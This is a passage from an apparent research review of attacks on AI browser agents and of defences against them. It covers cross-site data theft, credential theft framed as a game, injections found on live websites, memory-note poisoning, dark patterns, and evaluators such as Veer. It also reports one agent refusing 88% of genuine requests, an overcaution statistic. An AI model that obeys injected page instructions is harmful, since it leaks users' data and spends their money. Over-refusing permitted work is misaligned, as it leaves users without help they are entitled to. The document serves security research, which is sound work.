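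In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They checked what each agent could read and do, and whether it followed instructions on a test page when the user told it to. The table shows the results most relevant to this kind of theft.

| Browser | Read content embedded from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request | Followed the test page's instructions |
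|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner count the first four as exposed, but demonstrated the theft only on Atlas, where a page obtained information from another site embedded in it and an embedded page obtained information from the page around it. The other three agents had the access needed for the theft but refused to follow the page's instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried only simple instructions, so a more sophisticated attempt might have succeeded. The four products therefore share an exposure, but this experiment doesn't show that one deception works on all of them.

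The three safer browsers are also the less capable ones. Firefox's agent, for example, receives only the text of the main page and can't act on it. The exposed products also differ in what they can do. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen showed as dots, but Comet and Chrome with Gemini could not, and only Claude for Chrome would run its own code inside a page. An attack that depended on one of these abilities would fail on products without it.

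Some of the agents also mixed up information from different websites in their memory of earlier conversations. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a false statement on one site could later turn up in an answer about another, even without an injected instruction. For example, a user who asks for a bank's phone number might get one from a fake banking site the agent had read earlier.

Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic didn't reply. According to the paper, Perplexity hadn't replied either, but the University of Washington says it declined the report.

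### One test page and six products

LayerX, a security company, offers more direct evidence that a single deception can work on several products. It built a test page that presented stealing login details as part of a game, and asked six agents to play. All six copied the details from a file in an account where the user was signed in, and handed them over. LayerX had prepared the file, which was harmless.

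| Product | Vendor's response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Fixed |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Attempted a fix, which failed |
| Perplexity Comet | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou | No response |
| Genspark Browser | No response |
| Sigma Browser | No response |

LayerX contacted five of the vendors in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026. According to LayerX, only one of the six products had a working fix by the time Mascellino (2026) reported the findings on 24 June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. Mascellino's magazine had contacted the vendors, but the article doesn't include any replies from them.

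When products have the same weakness but don't share code, no single fix can cover them all. OpenAI's fix did not protect Comet or Sigma, and each company had to find its own.

LayerX doesn't report how many times it ran the test, so the success rate on each product could be well below 100%. It also doesn't say which models the products used. If several of them relied on the same company's model, the six successes would not be six independent results. The user had to ask the agent to play a game on the attacker's page, which is less common than asking it to compare prices or summarise an article.

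*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* describes 20 attacks on agents, some of them based on tricks that originally targeted people, and implements 18. The paper finds that ten established web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once untrusted page content can influence an agent. Like Hossen's study of approvals, it treats the agent as a confused deputy, in this case one that can't distinguish the steps of its task from an attack.

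### Is the common cause the framework, the model or the design?

The products in these two investigations come from competing companies, and neither Roesner and Kohlbrenner nor LayerX traces the problem to a shared framework. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points to a more general cause. An agent typically has tools for fetching pages, reading files, searching the browsing history and sending requests. Each tool moves data between areas that need different levels of trust, often without adequate controls.

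This basic design explains what an attacker could gain by deceiving an agent, but not how often the deception succeeds. In the Washington experiment, Atlas followed the test page's instructions, while three agents with similar access refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute those refusals to the models' safeguards. Whether one deception works on many agents therefore also depends on whether their models make the same mistakes.

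*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measures how often prompt injections that work on one model also work on others. On average, 82.5% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on another model, with a high of 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%.

In the benchmark, injections that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, usually worked on the other models too, but many that worked on weaker models failed on GPT-5. An attack that works on one model may not work on most of the others.

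A high transfer rate also doesn't prove that two models share a particular weakness. If a model fell for 85% of all injections, it would fall for about 85% of those that worked on GPT-5 even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Testing for a shared weakness therefore requires comparing the transfer rate with how often the second model falls for injections in general. The difference would matter little to an attacker, because the page would deceive both models either way.

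In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) developed hostile pages against one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and then showed them unchanged to two others. The table shows how often the agents completed the attacker's goal, averaged over the defences in the study.

| Model | Browser Use agent | Screenshot-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the original target | 96.6% | 98.3% |
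| Gemma-4-12B | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.7% | 83.9% |

The attacks were only slightly less effective on the new models. These are all fairly small models with weights that anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial agents. The tests also used an old version of Browser Use, 0.1.29.

The table shows that the problem isn't specific to Browser Use, because agents that worked only from screenshots did about as badly. But Zhang, Zhong and colleagues prepared separate pages for the two kinds of agent. The experiment therefore shows that a page that deceives one model can deceive another within the same kind of software, but not whether it would also work on different software.

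Even within one kind of software, the models sometimes responded differently. On the screenshot-only agents, attacks that asked the visitor to install a browser extension succeeded 68.1% of the time with Gemma and 33.3% with Muse. Muse avoided some attacks because it often pressed a key where the page required a click, not necessarily because it detected the deception.

Whether a deception works across agents also depends on the attacker's objective. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab describes a July 2026 preprint by Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues on agents that keep notes between sessions. Instructions planted in those notes could affect both the current session and later ones, but how well they worked varied by system, model and objective. Responses to ordinary cookie banners varied even more, with finished products handling the same banner in several different ways.

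This evidence suggests that a deception works on many agents more because of their basic design and the similarities between their models than because of shared frameworks. The agents all read untrusted pages and act with the user's authority, and many of their models can mistake a page's request for part of the task. The earlier tests of GPT-4o fit this explanation, since attack success varied by only nine percentage points across five frameworks. Ersoy and colleagues' results are the main evidence against it, because the same model fell for dark patterns far more often in some frameworks than in others.

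A deception that exploits how models read a page can work against more than one company's product, though shared handlers can still matter for narrower attacks.

### Has it happened on live websites?

Some live websites already contain instructions aimed at AI systems. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections, then checked the matches and removed harmless ones, such as tutorials. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts.

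They found another 3,312 injections through two services that scan the internet for connected servers. The table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387. An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
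| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about 81% of these injections, many of them to keep AI systems away from their content. The main targets were programs that collect text from the web, not agents that shop or log in for a user. Sites that try to detect AI visitors often do so in forms, forums or account sign-ups, by asking for a response that only a machine would give.

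Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and nearly all tried to replace the AI system's task directly. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then.

The injected instructions weren't very effective, however. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, and it was 0.6% overall for commercial models. Some injections failed because the page was too long for the model to process, not because the model resisted them. Each run also asked for only a single summary, so the test doesn't show what an agent with access to accounts would do.

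This is far below the success rates in most of the laboratory experiments. One likely reason is that researchers design attacks around a task and test them until they work, while many injections on live sites are crude or serve a different purpose. An agent doing everyday tasks would also rarely encounter these injections, since they were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains.

The problem may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl data that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. They also cite a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks on injections that use disguised text or appear only after a page has loaded. They note that neither report estimates how common injections are across the web.

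Researchers now have enough examples of injections to build tests from them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and each pair has one page with an observed injection and one without. The injections keep their original text, but the pages around them were rewritten to protect privacy. The pairs are test material, so 38,675 isn't a count of attacks on users.

Khodayari and colleagues list no purpose that involves a shared routine for cookie banners, pop-ups, logins or errors. The demonstrations of fake verification pages and stolen login details took place in tests. There is therefore no clear published case of an attacker using a framework's shared routine to deceive many agents on live websites.

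This absence is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A search for typical injection phrases can't find a misleading button or a fake error message that contains none of them. It can also miss injections in other languages, pages behind a login, and pages that change their content when an agent visits. The snapshot is more than a year old, and since then people have started using several of the products discussed here.

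Victims may not notice an attack. Users often see only the agent's final report, which may repeat a false claim the agent accepted. Even a user who finds an unexpected charge may not know which page caused it. A company that investigates the incident has little reason to publish the details, so other users of the same agent may not learn that their agents visited the same page.

If the ordinary dark patterns of commercial websites count as deception, then deception has probably already reached many agents. Many shopping sites used these designs years before agents began to shop, and agents have fallen for many of them in experiments. Agents that buy things on real sites have presumably paid for some extras their users didn't want, although nobody seems to have counted how often.

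A shared routine has probably affected privacy in a similar way. The cookie extension in older versions of Browser Use would have accepted tracking on any real website whose cookie notice it recognised, for every user with that set-up. This required no attacker, and the websites didn't need to detect that the visitor was an agent.

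## Which changes reduce the risk?

Replacing that cookie extension with one that refuses tracking would have protected every user of the affected set-up. Most of the other problems are harder to fix, because the bad choices come largely from models and developers don't control the pages that exploit them. Developers can still give agents safer defaults, check agents' actions before they take effect, move some decisions off the page, or try to make agents less alike.

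### Safer defaults

A dialog handler should act on its own only when the user has nothing to decide. An alert with a single "OK" button is the clearest case, since closing it commits the user to nothing. agent-browser roughly follows this rule, but it also accepts warnings about unsaved work, so an agent that leaves a half-finished form may lose something the user wanted to keep.

When there is a choice, the safer default depends on how refusing would affect the task. Refusing tracking or notifications rarely stops a task, so software can usually refuse them without asking the user. A payment or login may be essential to the task, and a mistake may be hard to undo, so the agent should ask the user, or stop if nobody answers. The following defaults apply this rule to the interruptions covered so far.

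| Interruption | Safer default | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Close it | Its text may still mislead the model |
| Cookie banner | Refuse | Some banners make refusing difficult |
| Request for notifications, location or webcam | Refuse | Some tasks need the permission |
| Confirm dialog | Let the model answer, and cancel if it doesn't | The model may misread the question |
| Payment, login or account access | Ask the user | The user may approve without reading |
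| Certificate warning | Stop and report it | Some harmless sites become unreachable |
| Error page that offers its own remedy | Ask before following the remedy | The agent finishes fewer tasks alone |

Nobody seems to have tested these defaults together, but there is evidence on some of them. Telling agents to refuse cookies prevented most acceptances in Saito and colleagues' experiment, and Hossen's check at the receiving service stopped every unauthorised request.

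Defaults that refuse or stop also make an agent less useful. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever leaked account details while sorting an inbox, but it left 88% of the genuine requests undone. Users may switch off a default that fails this often, so stopping makes most sense for the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

### The burden of questions

Asking the user gives the decision to the person who knows what they want, but it only helps if they read the question. If an agent asks 50 questions a day and one harmful request turns up every ten days, the user has to catch one harmful request among 500. If the agent asked only about the two most serious decisions each day, and these included the harmful request, the user would have to catch one among 20.

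When cookie banners ask the same question on site after site, many people accept tracking they don't want, and the European Commission has proposed changing the rules partly to "limit consent fatigue", according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The effect of habit is hard to isolate, though, because banner designs also push people to accept.

The evidence on supervised agents is mixed. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants avoided more dark patterns when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer of them. Each participant did only a few tasks, so the experiment can't show how carefully people would read the two-hundredth request. Measuring that would take a study lasting weeks, with occasional harmful requests among routine ones.

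Some software is designed to request the user's approval less often. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that looks for private information on a page and hides it from the agent. The add-on checks the page with a language model on the user's own computer, so it doesn't have to send the information elsewhere. For highly sensitive information, it pauses the agent until the user presses "Allow" or "Deny". For less sensitive information, it applies a private setting by default and lists the item in a side panel, where the user can change the setting without interrupting the task.

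Fourteen people tried PrivWeb on travel, shopping, entertainment and information tasks. They also tried a version with no notice or control and another with notice but no control. They felt their privacy was at less risk with PrivWeb, were more satisfied with it, and didn't report more mental effort. These are impressions from a short laboratory study, so they don't show that people made better decisions or would keep reading the prompts.

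The add-on also asks only about information it detects, so if it misses a sensitive item, the agent carries on without asking the user. Its average accuracy was 75.4%, although it reached 100% for some categories, including addresses and health information. Asking fewer questions therefore reduces the burden on users but makes them more dependent on the software that selects the questions.

### Checking each click

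A second model can check an agent's actions without involving the user. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) places an evaluator between the agent and the page. For each click the agent proposes, the evaluator receives a screenshot, the task and the position of the click. It classifies the click as legitimate, useless or deceptive. Only legitimate clicks go through, and the agent has to try something else if its click is rejected.

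The researchers trained the evaluator by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. They gave approving a deceptive click ten times the weight of rejecting a legitimate one. Another model then turned the evaluator's mistakes into short advice, which became part of the evaluator's instructions.

The training and test material came from 1,407 annotated screenshots, 497 of them with deceptive designs. The table compares results on 200 tasks with no evaluator, a small evaluator (Qwen3-VL-2B) and a larger one (UI-TARS-1.5-7B).

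| Agent's model | Deceived: none / small / large | Finished: none / small / large |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% / 0% / 1.5% | 43.5% / 35.5% / 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0% / 0% / 0.5% | 6.5% / 33.5% / 63.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% / 2.5% / 1.5% | 9.5% / 36.5% / 60.5% |

The paper reports a 53.8% overall reduction in deception, but most of the useful evidence comes from the UI-TARS agent. The other two agents were rarely deceived even without an evaluator, mainly because they rarely clicked anything relevant. Without the evaluator, GLM clicked an irrelevant part of the page in about 86.5% of its tasks. Much of GLM's improvement had little to do with security, because it came from the evaluator rejecting useless clicks and letting the agent try again.

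For UI-TARS, the small evaluator stopped all the deception but reduced the share of finished tasks by eight percentage points, probably by rejecting too many good clicks. The larger evaluator let a little deception through but raised the share of finished tasks by 14.5 points, so the benefit of adding an evaluator depends on its quality.

The larger evaluator increased the amount of text the models processed per task by about 63%, but the average time fell from 218 to 48 seconds because the agent took far fewer steps. That saving is uncertain, since the paper gives a limit of three steps per task but reports an average of more than 17 for the unprotected agent. The tests used static screenshots, so they don't show how well the evaluator would work on a page that changes as the agent uses it.

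### Correcting the page before acting

An evaluator that only accepts or rejects clicks can't solve every problem. If a shop has added a warranty to the cart, pressing "checkout" is the right next step for the purchase, but it also buys the warranty. *Before Acting, Change the State* describes a defence called Veer that removes the warranty and then lets the agent continue. It works as follows:

1. Veer extracts from the user's request what the user has authorised. Each entry must quote the request, so text on a web page can't add to the list.
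2. Before each action, it predicts what the action would commit the user to and compares this with the list.
3. If the action would do something unauthorised, Veer works out what has to change on the page and what has to stay the same.
4. It plans all the necessary steps before touching the page, then carries them out one at a time and checks the result of each.
5. It hands control back to the agent.

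If Veer can't settle whether an action is authorised, it looks for more evidence, and it doesn't let the action through on a guess.

The researchers tested Veer on websites from Ersoy and colleagues and shopping tasks from Shi and colleagues. Both the agent and Veer used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the table, "deceived" means a deceptive design achieved its intended result.

| Test | Deceived: without / with Veer | Finished: without / with Veer |
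|---|---|---|
| 88 cases with one dark pattern | 29.5% / 4.5% | 80.7% / 86.4% |
| 68 cases with several dark patterns | 54.4% / 14.7% | 66.2% / 72.1% |
| 315 shopping cases | 37.5% / 0.3% | 47.6% / 41.0% |

The fall in finished shopping tasks comes entirely from purchases that the test counted as unsafe. In 90 of the 315 cases, the site either diverted the agent or changed the price, and the test specified no safe way to finish. Unprotected agents finished 37 of those cases, every time by falling for the deception, while agents with Veer finished none. In the other 225 cases, Veer raised the share of finished tasks from 50.2% to 57.3%.

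Correcting the page worked much better than blocking the action. When Veer rejected unauthorised actions without correcting the page that prompted them, agents finished 51.1% of the cases with one dark pattern, down from 86.4%. The share deceived rose from 4.5% to 11.4%.

In one example, a user asked for the description of a laptop, and the agent was about to accept cookies in a banner. Veer opened the cookie options, found that this hadn't removed the consent, and continued until the consent was removed. The agent accepted cookies in all four cases of this kind without a defence and in none with Veer. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can refuse cookies even when refusing takes several steps.

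One confusing design on the news site deceived the agent in all three of its cases, with or without Veer. Veer relies on information available in the browser, so it can't correct a hidden change on the website's server. It also needs extra calls to the model, up to eight extra browser actions per task, and a request clear enough to show what the user wants. The tests used existing dark patterns, so they don't show how well Veer would work against a page an attacker designed to defeat it.

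The same experiments also tested a fixed warning about deceptive designs. In cases with one dark pattern, it cut the deception rate from 29.5% to 17.0%, and the agents finished as many tasks as they did without it. With several dark patterns, the warning reduced the rate only from 54.4% to 50.0%. A stricter defence that audited the agent's actions cut deception in the shopping cases to 9.5%, but agents finished only 10.2% of those cases.

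The researchers also tried the written advice from *Don't Click That* without its trained evaluator. Deception rose slightly in cases with one dark pattern, from 26 to 30 of 88, and fell slightly in the shopping cases. This fits the results in *Don't Click That*, where neither the advice nor the training reduced deception alone, but together they eliminated it for one agent. A developer who copied only the advice would probably get little protection.

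Neither paper's main results include separate figures for ordinary, benign pages. This gap matters because agents would spend most of their time on such pages, where every false alarm would waste the user's time without preventing any harm.

### Taking the decision off the page

Agents are safest when websites don't show them consent banners at all. A user could choose a tracking preference once, and the browser could send it to every website automatically. The signal would be the same whether a person or an agent was using the browser, so the agent's model would have no choice to get wrong. Global Privacy Control is an existing signal of this kind, but it only helps on websites that obey it.

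The European Commission proposed making websites obey such signals in Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025. Heer (2026), in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*, points out that even under this version, publishers and media companies seemed free to ignore the signal and ask for consent.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the signal from its text of 18 June 2026. Google was central to the lobbying against it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In a position paper that Heer quotes, Google said the provision relied on a "proven-failed architecture". The privacy group noyb called the Council's decision baffling and expects Europeans to have to make "billions of clicks per year" as a result. In September, 19 organisations, businesses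 and academics backed the call to "kill the cookie banner" in noyb's *Open Letter*.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the negotiating position that member states agreed on 21 October, which leaves out the signal. Under it, websites wouldn't need consent for cookies that serve any of six purposes, such as counting visitors or measuring advertisements matched only to the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, notes that most other cookies would still require consent.

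None of this was law by late October. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 25 October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Parliament could try to restore the signal, but it would have to persuade the member states.

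The Council's version would help agents less than the signal would. Some sites could drop their banners, but sites that track visitors for advertising would mostly keep them. The four-month wait depends on a site remembering who refused, so an agent that starts each task with an empty browser profile would probably look like a new visitor and be asked again.

Websites could also publish rules for agents. Marro and colleagues propose a permission manifest, a file that lists what agents may do on a site. A site can use it to forbid clicks on certain buttons, limit how often an agent posts, or require a person's confirmation before an action. A travel site, for example, could let agents check for available seats but require a person to approve the booking. The file can also point agents to an interface made for software, which would let them avoid the site's banners and pop-ups.

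Manifests could make agents' work more predictable for honest websites, and might reduce CAPTCHAs and blocked tasks. But they would do little against deception, because the website writes the file. A shop that profits from unwanted warranties has no reason to require confirmation before selling one, and a criminal can publish any rules. So an agent would have to treat a manifest as limits on its actions, never as permission to do something the user hadn't requested.

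Compliance is also voluntary. Marro and colleagues model the proposal on robots.txt, which major search engines generally follow but many data collectors ignore. They expect the most interest from shops, booking services and documentation sites, and less from sites that depend on people seeing advertisements. Nobody seems to have published a measurement yet of whether manifests make agents safer.

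### Would more varied agents be safer?

If shared routines make agents predictable, developers could try varying those routines. No published experiment seems to have randomised browser agents' routines, so the evidence is indirect. Agents already differ in frameworks and models, but many deceptions that work on one agent also work on others.

Random variation may also just spread errors around. Suppose 10,000 agents each encounter a confirm dialog that would cost the user money. If their handler accepts every confirm dialog, all 10,000 accept it. If the handler answers at random, about 5,000 accept the first such dialog, but after five, about 97% of the agents have accepted at least one. Assigning each agent a permanent answer at random would keep the number at about 5,000, but which users were safe would depend only on luck.

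A random handler would also cancel half of the actions users wanted, such as deleting a file they had asked the agent to delete. A handler that asked users to confirm high-stakes actions would protect all 10,000 of them from automatic acceptance. Every agent would still behave in the same way, but this predictability would do little harm because the response is safe.

Variation is more useful when each option is already reasonably safe and the main worry is that every agent will fail at once. A company could run two models from different developers and require both to approve a large payment. It isn't clear how much using different models would add, though. In *Don't Click That*, the UI-TARS agent was deceived in only 1.5% of tasks when the evaluator used the same model, and Veer also shared its model with the agent. A separate check seems to help even without a different model, perhaps because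 it covers only one question.

Diversity can also slow down repairs. Suppose a deception fools 1,000 agents a day, all on one framework, and the maintainers stop it after three days, for a total of 3,000. Now suppose the agents are split equally among five frameworks with the same weakness, and the five teams take 3, 10, 20, 30 and 60 days to stop it. The deception fools 200 agents a day on each framework until that framework is fixed, so the total is 200 × 123, or 24,600. Using five frameworks would lower the total only if enough of them didn't have the weakness, or if the single framework's maintainers were slow.

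In the LayerX test, only one of six vulnerable products got a working fix, which resembles the case with several slow repairs. Central patching can also fail, as PHP's incomplete first fix showed, and a faulty update would reach everyone at once.

For most routines, a safe shared rule with fast updates therefore looks better than deliberate variation. Variation is easiest to justify where updates are slow and simultaneous failures would do much more damage than the same number of failures spread over time.

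### Who can make the changes

Framework maintainers can act soonest. They can refuse cookies by default, stop answering confirm dialogs automatically, and add a check before payments, all in an ordinary release. These changes reach only developers who update, and those developers can still switch the defaults off. Maintainers should also publish how each version handles common interruptions, because developers can't easily correct a default they don't know about.

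Model developers are mainly responsible for trained habits. They can reward a model for reporting that it couldn't finish a task safely, and test it on tasks where the easiest way to finish harms the user. An improvement would reach agents on many frameworks, but developers would need to repeat the tests for each new model and for the frameworks their customers use.

Browser makers and password managers can enforce rules that the model can't override. They can keep passwords hidden from the agent, as 1Password's login handover does, and refuse to fill them in on the wrong site or over an unencrypted connection. But they usually have no information about the user's task, so they can't determine whether a genuine approval screen is related to it.

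Services that hold people's accounts can limit the damage by checking what the user authorised, as in Hossen's experiment. Banks and email providers have some reason to pay for these checks, since fraud loses them money and customers. A shop that earns more when an agent misses an extra charge has the opposite incentive.

Regulators can change that incentive by requiring websites to obey a browser's privacy signal or by penalising manipulative designs. Either measure would help people as well as agents. But legislation is slow. Eleven months after the Commission proposed its cookie reform, Parliament still had no position on it. And a new law would not deter most criminals who run fake login pages, so protection against those pages has to come from the agent, the browser or the service whose page the criminals copy.
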